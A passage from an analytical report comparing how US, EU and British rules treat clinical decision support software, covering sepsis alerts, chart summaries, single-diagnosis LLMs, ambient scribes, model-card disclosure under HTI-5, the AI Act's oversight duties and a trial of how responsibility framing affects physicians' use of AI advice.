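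The two radiology examples differ in who interprets the image. When the software only summarises written findings, the radiologist has already examined the scan and can compare the draft with what they saw. But if the software interprets the scan itself, its suggestion may affect what the radiologist sees, as it probably did in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues.

However, wrong advice can also mislead people who work from text, as it did the junior residents in Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' experiment. A tool like theirs, which estimates risk from written reports, would meet the first criterion because a radiologist's report counts as medical information. It would count as a device only if it failed one of the other criteria. The experiment was small, but it gives a reason to doubt that the type of input is a good guide to how much a tool will influence its users.

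### A sepsis alert, a summary and a single diagnosis

Sepsis alerts are the clearest case of decision support that counts as a device. FDA's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis from patient data and alerts a clinician, because it gives a specific output and supports an urgent decision. Enforcement discretion would not help the developer, since the software would still have to meet the fourth criterion.

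The software that ranked Mrs Adler on the ward list is harder to classify. FDA regards software that uses hourly oxygen and heart rate measurements to detect deterioration and alert a clinician as a device that fails all four criteria. Mrs Adler's score never triggered an alert and only moved her up the list. If the software used hourly measurements, it would still fail the first criterion. If it used only laboratory results and occasional vital signs, its status would depend on whether the ranking counted as a specific output for an urgent decision. It probably does, because the ranking is meant to get doctors to the sickest patients sooner, but FDA gives no example of a ranked list of patients.

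A chart summary will usually fall outside device regulation. FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can qualify as Non-Device CDS. One of its examples gathers care instructions for discharge papers, but none uses a language model to select which parts of a 300-page record a doctor will read. FDA mentions AI only once, in a list of methods that a developer might need to describe.

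The fourth criterion is also hard to apply to summaries. It concerns whether clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, but the summary of Mrs Adler's record made no recommendation. It left out her penicillin reaction, and the doctor chose the drug himself. FDA expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", and a developer could apply the same standard to a summary. But it is uncertain whether FDA would treat a single omission as a reason to regulate the product.

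An LLM that names one diagnosis has the least certain regulatory status of the three. FDA says it will exercise enforcement discretion for software that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, and sometimes gives only one because the alternatives are "highly improbable". An LLM might qualify for this discretion if it suggests influenza for an otherwise healthy patient who tests positive during an outbreak. One that tells Mrs Adler's doctor "pneumonia" should not qualify, because a blood clot was a realistic alternative.

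The same product could therefore qualify for enforcement discretion for one patient but not for the next. Someone also has to decide when the alternatives are improbable enough to leave out. If the LLM makes that judgement, its confidence, which may be misplaced, determines whether the doctor sees them. Surveying doctors would not reliably settle the question either, since most physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial were initially wrong about where to send the patient.

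The LLM would also have to meet the fourth criterion. Its developer can list the patient data the LLM used and link to guidelines, but may not be able to say which facts led to the diagnosis, and the LLM's own explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. FDA allows complex and proprietary software to qualify if clinicians get adequate background information, so an LLM could qualify, but it is unclear how much information would be adequate.

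### Does a chance to review prevent reliance?

The fourth criterion links a clinician's ability to review a recommendation with the developer's intent that the clinician not rely primarily on it. In experiments, clinicians have relied on wrong advice even when they could review it, including the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, who had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Explanations barely helped in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

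These results do not test FDA's recommendations directly, because neither experiment gave clinicians all the information FDA describes. A doctor who learned that a model had never been tested on patients over 80 might trust it less with an 85-year-old. But more information could also increase trust, as performance figures did in one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed.

A tool's legal status also depends on how the developer intends it to be used, and clinicians may use it differently. In a hypothetical test of a new tool, 38 of 40 clinicians can find and explain the basis for its recommendations. The developer then plants wrong recommendations in cases that the clinicians would get right 75% of the time on their own, and they get only 45% right. The first result suggests that the tool meets the fourth criterion, but the second shows that many clinicians followed wrong recommendations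 despite being able to review them.

FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to determine whether they meet the criterion, but it does not ask them to include wrong recommendations in the test. It also does not define how much reliance is "primary". Including deliberately wrong recommendations would be cheap compared with running a clinical trial, and would measure the behaviour assumed in the law.

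On a more favourable reading of the criterion, Congress may have meant to decide who is responsible for checking software, without predicting how well they would do it. Doctors can misuse textbooks too, but few people would want FDA to approve textbooks. On this view, software that shows its evidence to a trained professional is more like a textbook than a pacemaker. The comparison is stronger for a tool that retrieves a guideline than for one that picks a diagnosis for a particular patient, because a textbook leaves the doctor to decide what applies to the patient.

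### The case for lighter regulation

Critics of FDA's 2022 guidance argued that it imposed unnecessary conditions with little basis in the statute and held back useful software, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy made a similar objection in April 2024. When FDA replaced the guidance, Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

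The old position on single recommendations was hard to defend on safety grounds. If software had found one suitable antibiotic, its developer could make it look less like a device by adding two worse ones. Sivaraman and colleagues' sepsis trial gives little reason to think the added options would help, since showing physicians several options did not significantly improve their choices.

Delaying a tool can also harm patients. Suppose a tool would prevent 30 wrong treatments a year in a hospital and cause ten. A one-year review that halved the number it caused would prevent five wrong treatments in each later year, but the hospital would have 20 more during the review than if it had used the tool. The tool would have to stay in use for four years after the review to make up for the delay, and many hospitals would have replaced it by then. If the tool would instead cause 30 wrong treatments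 a year and prevent ten, every month of delay would protect patients.

It is hard to tell whether a tool is exempt or regulated as a device. The FDA recommends that developers of exempt software describe their validation results, but it does not check those results before sale. The exemption does give developers a reason to disclose how their tools work, because a tool whose workings are hidden may be regulated as a device. This disclosure is useful if someone at the hospital reads it and can judge it.

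FDA also made the changes without first asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes the changes as incremental. That is true for sepsis alerts and image analysis, which FDA still regulates, but the changes could matter a good deal for an LLM that offers a single diagnosis.

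### The EU's Rule 11

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a medical device if its developer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment, even if a clinician can review its output. Rule 11 sets its risk class. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health.

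Developers can certify class I products themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body must certify products in higher classes. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that almost no medical device software is in class I under the current rule. A long-term cardiovascular risk score that FDA chooses not to regulate would therefore probably need review by a notified body in the EU.

Rule 11 is closer than the US criteria to the idea of indirect influence, because it asks what decisions the information feeds into and what harm they could do. It may also be burdensome for low-risk tools. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a new version. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reports that a Commission official described the aim as matching a product's class more closely to its clinical risk. The proposal uses these classes:

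| Patient's situation | General rule | Software meant to "drive" care | Software meant to "inform" care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Non-serious | IIa | – | – |

The proposal puts software in class I unless one of these categories applies. But the categories seem to cover every situation, as COCIR, a trade association for medical technology companies, points out in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026). COCIR adds that the categories overlap and that the highest applicable class prevails. So a sepsis alert meant only to inform doctors could end up in class III because sepsis is a critical situation.

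COCIR also objects that a manufacturer could choose the word "inform" to get a lower class. The international definitions it cites would not settle whether Mrs Adler's summary only informs care. They treat gathering information from a record as informing care without prompting immediate action, but her doctor prescribed a drug within the hour, partly because of what the summary left out.

COCIR would replace this distinction with professional oversight. Software for critical situations would be in class III if nobody reviewed its output, but in class IIa if a health professional did. Regulators would ask whether the professional can reject the output and whether the review is more than a formality. This is easier to check than a manufacturer's choice of verb. But it would lower the class by two steps on the assumption that oversight works, which the experiments give reason to doubt. A fairer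 version would allow the lower class only with evidence that clinicians catch a good share of the tool's errors.

The revision is not yet law. In June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026) reported that member states were still examining it. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*.

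### Ambient scribes in Britain

The UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, clarified the status of ambient scribes on 29 July 2026. Under its *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, a scribe is not a medical device if the manufacturer intends it only to transcribe or summarise consultations. Software is also not a medical device if it drafts letters or discharge summaries from existing information, or suggests billing and diagnostic codes for conditions mentioned aloud.

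A scribe becomes a device if the manufacturer gives it a medical purpose. The MHRA's examples include a scribe that suggests diagnoses as "generated insights" and one that orders tests without a clinician's approval. A disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis does not exempt it if the advertising implies otherwise. Even a scribe that only summarises, which would not otherwise be a device, becomes one if its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

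This approach discourages exaggerated claims but takes little account of how the software affects a decision. If Mrs Adler's doctor had said aloud that he was undecided between pneumonia and a clot, and the scribe had written down only pneumonia, the scribe could still have remained outside device law, because the MHRA states that unintended outputs do not in themselves give a product a new purpose. The regulator does expect manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and it prefers design changes to warnings.

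The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors, objects to the decision. In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision not to regulate all automated voice*, it argues that scribes judge what is important enough to include, and that a summary which informs treatment is decision support "in all but name". It also expects that more of the responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and hospitals. The technology industry body techUK welcomed the clarity of the guidance in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026).

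The college is right about influence, but it is less clear how much protection patients have lost. In October 2025, the NHS had asked suppliers on its planned registry of scribes to hold class I device status, according to the NHS's *Latest news*. British manufacturers need outside certification only from class IIa upwards, so class I would not have required an independent test of accuracy. It would have required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA. Those duties could matter more than a check before sale, because a scribe's omissions may come to light only months later.

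NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires suppliers to follow a clinical safety standard whether or not the product is a medical device. It also tells hospitals to keep a hazard log and audit the notes. In their joint letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the MHRA ask hospital boards to consider automation bias and check whether new features change a product's legal status.

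The table gives the likely position of the three tools in each jurisdiction. The EU column uses the current Rule 11.

| Tool | US | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Device | Device, probably class IIb or III | Device, probably class IIa or IIb |
| Chart summary with no recommendations | Probably not a device | Depends on the stated purpose | Probably not a device |
| LLM that names one diagnosis | Uncertain; FDA may choose not to enforce | Device, class IIa or higher | Device, probably class IIa |

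Summaries are the most lightly regulated item in the table, although their omissions may be the hardest errors for a clinician to notice. Regulating every summary as a high-risk device would be excessive, since doctors also miss old letters when they work without one. Requiring tests only for omissions of allergies, medicines and serious diagnoses would address the main danger at much lower cost.

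## What must developers disclose about a tool that informs decisions?

When a hospital buys a chart summary or a risk score that device law exempts, no regulator has checked it. For almost two years, the rules for electronic health records at least required US developers to describe many of their predictive tools to customers. The government has abolished that requirement with effect from 28 December 2026.

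### How record rules reached decision support

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, has certified health-record software since 2010. Certification is voluntary for developers, but National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that hospitals and doctors must use certified software to join a programme that protects them from Medicare payment cuts. In 2024, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians reported having certified software, according to Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

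A condition of certification therefore affects almost every US hospital, whether or not the FDA regards a particular tool as a device. ONC (2024) used this reach to set new requirements for decision support in a rule known as HTI-1. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the rule's definition of a predictive tool as technology that learns relationships from training data and produces a "prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation, or analysis". Unlike the device criteria, this definition does not depend on how urgent the decision is or whether a clinician can review the basis for the output. Mrs Adler's risk score would fit the definition whether it triggered an alert or only re-sorted a list. The summary of her record is a harder case, because it depends on whether condensing a record counts as analysing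 it.

Developers did not have to offer predictive tools, but from January 2025 those that included one in certified software had to supply its source attributes, the facts that make up a model card. There were 31 source attributes, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), they had to publish information about how they managed them, and the software had to let a limited group of users revise the source attributes. A hospital could therefore put its own test results next to the developer's.

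### A model card for an imagined sepsis model

The entries below are invented and cover only some of the attributes.

| Source attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and funding | Northfield Records, from its own revenue |
| Output | A score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, which is not a percentage risk |
| Intended use | To prompt a nurse or doctor to assess an adult on a general ward for sepsis |
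| Uses out of scope | Children, maternity wards and intensive care |
| Training data | 310,000 admissions to six city hospitals from 2018 to 2022, with billing codes as the sign of sepsis |
| Known risks | Misses more cases in patients under 35; unreliable without a complete blood count |
| Validation | 48,000 admissions to two other hospitals, 5% of them with sepsis; at a score of 20, sensitivity was 70% and specificity 85% |
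| Maintenance | The developer checks performance once a year |

The mention of billing codes should worry a buyer most. Epic's first sepsis model also learned from billing codes, and it took outside researchers to show how rarely it identified patients before clinicians had acted. A model card could have been even more useful for the algorithm that selected patients for extra care by their expected costs. An entry reading "predicts next year's spending" would have revealed the flaw to a careful reader.

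A hospital can use the validation entry to estimate how many alerts its own staff would get and how many would be correct. At the two test hospitals, about 20% of alerts would have been correct. If only 2% of a hospital's patients have sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 161 alerts per 1,000 patients, of which 14 (9%) would be correct. The hospital might then choose a higher threshold, or decide that it has too few nurses to use the tool. The estimate assumes that the model performs equally well at the new site. That is doubtful because the results of Epic's model varied so much between health systems, so a hospital still needs a local test even if the card is good.

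### What HTI-5 removes

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven. It received more than 6,400 comments, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared on 28 October 2026 and is known as HTI-5. It removes only 14 criteria, but the seven it revises include the one for decision support. National Law Review and Legal 500 describe these changes:

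| Requirement | Under HTI-5 |
|---|---|
| Source attributes for predictive tools | Removed |
| Source attributes for evidence-based tools, such as reminders that follow a guideline | Removed |
| Users' access to source attributes, and the ability to revise them | Removed |
| Developers' risk management for predictive tools | Removed |
| Feedback from users on evidence-based tools | Kept |
| Range of patient data that the criterion covers for predictive tools | Narrowed |

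The feedback requirement addresses a tool's influence more directly than anything on a model card. According to HIMSS, the software must be able to export a record of what the user did in response to the tool, along with the user's identity, the time and the place. But the version ONC kept covers only evidence-based tools, so developers need not provide this export for a sepsis score.

The health department estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7%. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it doesn't show what model cards cost. According to Legal 500, ONC assumes that developers will spend the savings on innovation instead of lowering their prices.

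### Did anyone read the model cards?

ONC gave four reasons for its proposal. It said that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards, and that the benefits it had predicted had not appeared. It also said that companies outside the certification programme sold similar AI without having to provide cards, which certified developers considered unfair, and that removing the duty would encourage innovation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, quotes and disputes these reasons in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026).

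The argument about burden depends heavily on how many hospitals use the cards. Suppose a developer spends 300 hours a year on a card, and each hospital that wants the same information would otherwise spend 20 hours obtaining it. The card saves work overall if more than 15 hospitals would have sought the information. Epic's second sepsis model was in 731 hospitals by August 2025, so 15 is about 2% of its customers. A start-up with eight customers would spend more time on the card than it saved them, although the card might still prevent a bad purchase.

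In its proposal, ONC said there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. This is weak evidence that nobody had, because the requirement was less than a year old and a hospital committee that reads a model card before a purchase has little reason to say so publicly. For the final rule, ONC relied on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information, according to National Law Review. Developers had an interest in reporting this, though they may also be best placed to know.

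Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians opened the cards but argues, as some commenters did, that their main readers were hospital governance, procurement and safety teams. If so, counting views would greatly understate the cards' value. A committee might read a card once, which the log would record as a single view, and then raise the alert threshold for 20,000 patients. This is a good reason not to judge the cards by what happens at the bedside, but it doesn't show that committees read them.

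In August 2022, California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office began asking hospitals about bias in the decision tools they bought. Many hospitals relied on the vendor's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how the model was built, often because the vendor treated that information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this affected bias. These findings show that hospitals needed more information, but they are also weaker evidence that the cards met that need, because the inquiry began more than two years before the cards became compulsory.

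The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. About 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency in AI as important. The letter reports that CHAI deployed its own model cards in 36 health systems, which is better evidence of demand because people can consider a document important and never open it.

Neither side seems to have measured whether the cards changed any decisions, though this would not be hard to do. Researchers could present the same hypothetical sepsis model to 40 hospital committees, give half of them the card, and compare how many in each group noticed the billing codes, what thresholds they chose and how many declined the tool. Without such a study, the evidence supports California's suggestion of revising the cards better than it supports abolishing them. ONC could have dropped the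 requirement to show the cards to clinicians during care and kept a shorter version for buyers.

The complaint about unequal treatment is stronger. A certification programme can bind only developers who seek certification, so ONC could not have removed the inequality by extending the disclosure duty to all developers. Bonta replies that this does not justify adopting the lowest standard in the market, particularly when nearly all hospitals use certified record systems.

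The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision support criterion as it was, according to TechTarget. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that other hospital and clinician commenters objected that removing the criterion would shift the work of vetting AI onto them. Nonalgorithmic says ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but considered the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the federal non-discrimination rule. But the FDA does not review software that is exempt from device law, so hospitals cannot rely on it to vet those tools. ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule, perhaps HTI-6.

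### What hospitals can still ask for

A hospital's purchase contract can require the developer to disclose the source attributes. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring them again with every update to the model. With a written statement, the hospital can check the tool's later performance against what the developer said, and it has grounds for complaint if the developer misled it. Bonta's letter, for example, mentions a settlement between the Texas attorney general and a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products.

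A group of 40 hospitals has the bargaining power to make disclosure a condition of the sale, but a rural hospital with one person in charge of software may have to accept the standard terms. Legal 500 reports that some commenters expected developers to charge extra for features ONC no longer requires. ONC answered that customers were probably already paying for those features and would now be able to see the price.

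Developers may also keep their model cards voluntarily. National Law Review notes that removing a criterion does not oblige anyone to remove the function from a product. But a card is useful only if someone updates it. If Northfield retrained its sepsis model in 2028 and left the 2025 validation figures on display, a buyer could mistake them for the new model's figures, which might be worse than having none. CHAI's cards could give hospitals a common format to ask for, although a developer can decline to fill one in.

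If a tool is a medical device, labelling duties still apply. For exempt software, the FDA recommends similar disclosures, but its guidance is not binding.

### What patients learn

A patient usually has no way of knowing that software influenced a decision. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, addresses part of this problem. A health facility, clinic or doctor's practice that uses generative AI to produce a message about a patient's clinical information must disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a human. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the message.

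The man who writes about his sore calf after hip surgery gets the notice if software answers him directly. He doesn't get it if a hurried doctor reads the software's draft, corrects the ibuprofen dose and sends it, even though both replies may fail to mention a possible clot. Chen and colleagues' study of oncologists showed that editing a draft does not remove its influence.

The exemption is defensible because the doctor has taken responsibility for the message, and patients would probably stop reading a notice that appeared on every reply. Many patients say they are comfortable with AI as long as their doctor can overrule it. But the exemption requires only that a review take place, and a review can last four seconds. Other state laws still apply to the content. Bonta warns in his letter that using generative AI to draft patient notes, messages or medical orders that contain erroneous or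 misleading information could be illegal in California.

The law would not have required anyone to tell Mrs Adler about the risk score, the summary or the draft note, because all three went to her doctor and none was a message to her.

### Describing the tool and describing its effect

A model card describes a tool, but the tool's influence also depends on what people do with it. Bonta's letter gives an example from the University of California San Francisco, where an algorithm predicted which patients would miss appointments so that staff could double-book those slots. Staff ended up double-booking poorer and marginalised patients more often. A card could have shown that the training data reflected unequal access to care, but not whether staff would respond to a high score by double-booking the slot or by phoning the patient to offer help with transport.

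The same is true of over-reliance. Suppose two hospitals buy Northfield's model and receive identical cards. At one, nurses examine the patient after each alert and also check on other patients who worry them. At the other, nurses have come to take the absence of an alert as reassurance. The second hospital will miss more cases of sepsis among patients the model does not flag, and its staff could not learn this from the card.

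Developers could disclose the results of a usability test that includes wrong outputs. These results would give buyers an estimate of how often a wrongly low score misleads nurses who would otherwise have recognised sepsis, and would also be useful for the FDA's fourth criterion. However, the developer would still have chosen the cases, and the nurses would have known they were taking part in a test.

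## Does making the clinician responsible keep the influence in check?

Because a tool's effect depends on how people use it, many rules make a person answerable for that use. Some require someone at the hospital to oversee the software, and others let a court hold the doctor liable when a patient is harmed. Such rules limit a tool's influence only if responsibility makes clinicians better at telling correct output from incorrect output, or leads someone else to improve the tool.

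### Oversight duties in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, places its main duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output and override it. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, a possible tendency to over-rely on the output, particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision.

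That describes decision support well, but awareness is a weak requirement. A developer could perhaps meet it with a paragraph in the manual, and physicians with 20 hours of training in AI still followed wrong advice. Article 26 is more demanding because it binds the deployer, which here is the clinic or hospital using the system. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. The Act does not settle whether "support" includes time. If it does, a hospital that gives one doctor thirty patients and a page of generated text about each could be in breach, even though the doctor signed every note.

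According to The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), a medical tool is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the vast majority of AI devices, including decision support software, meet both conditions. Class I devices that need no outside assessment may not be high-risk. A tool's class under device law therefore also determines whether anyone has to oversee it under the AI Act. If a revision of Rule 11 moved a tool down to class I, the tool could lose both the outside review and the oversight duties.

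The Legal 500 reports that some assessments have not counted ambient scribes as medical devices when they only draft notes for a doctor to confirm, but that opinion is moving towards treating scribes as devices that need outside assessment. The MHRA has taken the opposite position in Britain.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

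| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as triage of emergency patients | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that lawfully selling one unit before that date is enough to exempt later sales of the same model, if it is unchanged. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool in 2030 might therefore have no duties under Article 26 because another hospital bought the first copy in July 2028.

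This also gives developers a reason to leave a poor design alone. Suppose a developer learns in 2029 that doctors keep missing a warning at the bottom of a summary. If moving the warning counts as a significant change, the developer must make the whole product comply with the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so it will matter a great deal whether public hospitals count as public authorities.

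One duty already applies to hospitals, but the Omnibus weakened it. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development, and Cuatrecasas notes that the new article doesn't require anyone to reach a specific level.

The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. Manufacturers had lobbied for the AI requirements to apply to them only through device law. The Omnibus gave that arrangement to machinery makers but not to device manufacturers. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, calls this "not the outcome" it sought. Manufacturers could still get the arrangement through the revision of device law that began with the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). In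 Taylor Wessing's reading, the revision would make device law the main framework and leave the AI Act a limited role.

The European Parliament's health committee supports removing duplicate requirements and wants the Commission to write tailored rules for AI devices. Calea Europeană reports that the committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documenting and overseeing high-risk devices. The committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, and the full Parliament is due to vote between 14 and 17 December. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing, but it is still unclear whether device law would protect patients as well as Article 14 would. Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, but it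 does not mention automation bias.

### A US duty that covers almost every tool

US federal law imposes no general duty to oversee clinical AI. The closest thing is a 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars health organisations that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, even a paper flowchart for triage. The rule therefore applies to the sepsis alert, the ranked list and the summary, whether or not the FDA regards them as devices.

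Section 92.210 of the rule also requires organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure one of these characteristics, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported at the time that the health department had removed several compliance resources from its website and was reorganising, which made future enforcement uncertain.

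On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The Department of Health and Human Services, which calls the ruling a "partial vacatur", announced in June 2026 that the core protections remain in effect (HHS, 2026). The duty on decision support tools therefore appears to stand for the other characteristics the rule covers, though it may change little if nobody enforces it.

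Two gaps would remain even with strong enforcement. A hospital needs to know a tool's inputs to tell whether it uses race or age, and that will be harder once HTI-5 ends the duty to supply source attributes. Checking inputs would also have missed the cost-based algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined, because it did not use race. The general ban on discrimination would still have applied to that algorithm, but a hospital would have had to study its results to notice the problem. The second gap is that the rule does not cover a tool that misleads doctors equally often about every group of patients.

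### When does a score become the decision?

All these duties assume that a person makes the decision and the software only informs it. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar assumption about credit scores in December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in outline and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

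The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The court held that calculating the score was itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The lender could not explain the score to the woman, and without this ruling the agency would not have had to.

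The ruling concerned credit, so applying it to hospitals is inference. A wrong clinical score can have significant effects, and predicting someone's health counts as a form of profiling under the GDPR. It is harder to decide when a doctor "draws strongly" on a score. Suppose a tool rates 600 emergency patients with chest pain as low-risk, and doctors send 582 of them home. That looks like the reliance on a score in SCHUFA. But if the same doctors would have sent 570 of them home without the tool, it may have changed only a few decisions. A high rate of agreement is weaker evidence of reliance in a clinic than in lending, because a doctor has usually examined the patient, while a lender may know little about an applicant beyond the score.

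Mrs Adler's place on the ward list is arguably a better candidate than a score the doctor considers at the bedside. The software set the order, the doctor started at the top, and nobody asked whether she or the patient in fourth place should come first. A wait of two and a half hours might be significant enough, depending on what was wrong with her.

If a clinical score counted as an automated decision, a hospital in the EU could use it on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest. Patients could also ask for a human to intervene. Hospitals might respond by collecting evidence that their doctors often depart from the score. That would create a bad incentive, because the easiest way to produce such evidence is to reject some correct advice.

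Under a related test in the AI Act, software for one of the listed uses can avoid high-risk status if it does not materially influence decisions. But the exception does not apply to software that profiles people, so it would probably not help the developer of a triage score.

### Does responsibility change how doctors use the advice?

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu tested this directly with licensed physicians in China. They randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and analysed 96, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from the national licensing exam. For each case, they recorded an initial diagnosis and a confidence rating, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the model's.

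The groups differed in what they read about responsibility. One read that physicians bore full responsibility, and another that physicians shared it equally with the AI's developers. The "dynamic" group saw a reminder of responsibility when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had none of these arrangements.

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
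|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 points |
| Full | 59.6% | 19.3 points |
| Equal | 49.6% | 38.3 points |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 4.0 points |

Physicians in the dynamic group scored 12.5 points higher on accuracy than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). The estimated effect of full responsibility was close to zero, but its interval runs from 8.9 points worse to 9.8 points better. Liu and Wu conclude that liability pressure alone may not be enough to overcome cognitive biases.

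I would expect the control group to have felt responsible already, since that is how medicine trains doctors to think.

If so, they learned nothing new from the full-responsibility statement. The comparison between full and equal responsibility is then more informative, and physicians with full responsibility did ten points better (P = 0.047). This only weakly supports keeping the clinician responsible, because it is one of six comparisons and barely reaches the usual threshold for significance.

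The confidence figures support the same conclusion. They seem to compare each physician's average confidence with their share of correct answers, since a gap of 4 points on individual cases would mean that physicians almost always knew when they were wrong. If so, physicians who shared responsibility were probably much too sure of themselves. But a small gap does not prove good judgement. A physician who is 70% sure of every answer and gets seven out of ten right has no gap, but cannot tell which three are wrong.

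The equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses about equally often, and more often than the other two groups. Yet the equal group ended up with the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group with the highest. If both saw the same advice, the dynamic group must have been better at choosing when to follow it. But the article does not give GPT-5.2's own score on the ten cases. A recent model should do well on exam questions, and it is hard to see how following good advice more often could have left the equal group less accurate than the control group. With 24 physicians in each group, chance differences in initial diagnoses could explain part of the result.

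The reminder may also have worked simply because it interrupted physicians at a useful moment. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt, and they acknowledge that alert fatigue could weaken the effect over time. They filed a plan before collecting data but registered the trial with a clinical registry only afterwards, and the journal's editor advises readers to assess the trial's claims carefully. No patient could be harmed or sue, so the physicians' responsibility was only nominal.

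### The risk of following and the risk of overriding

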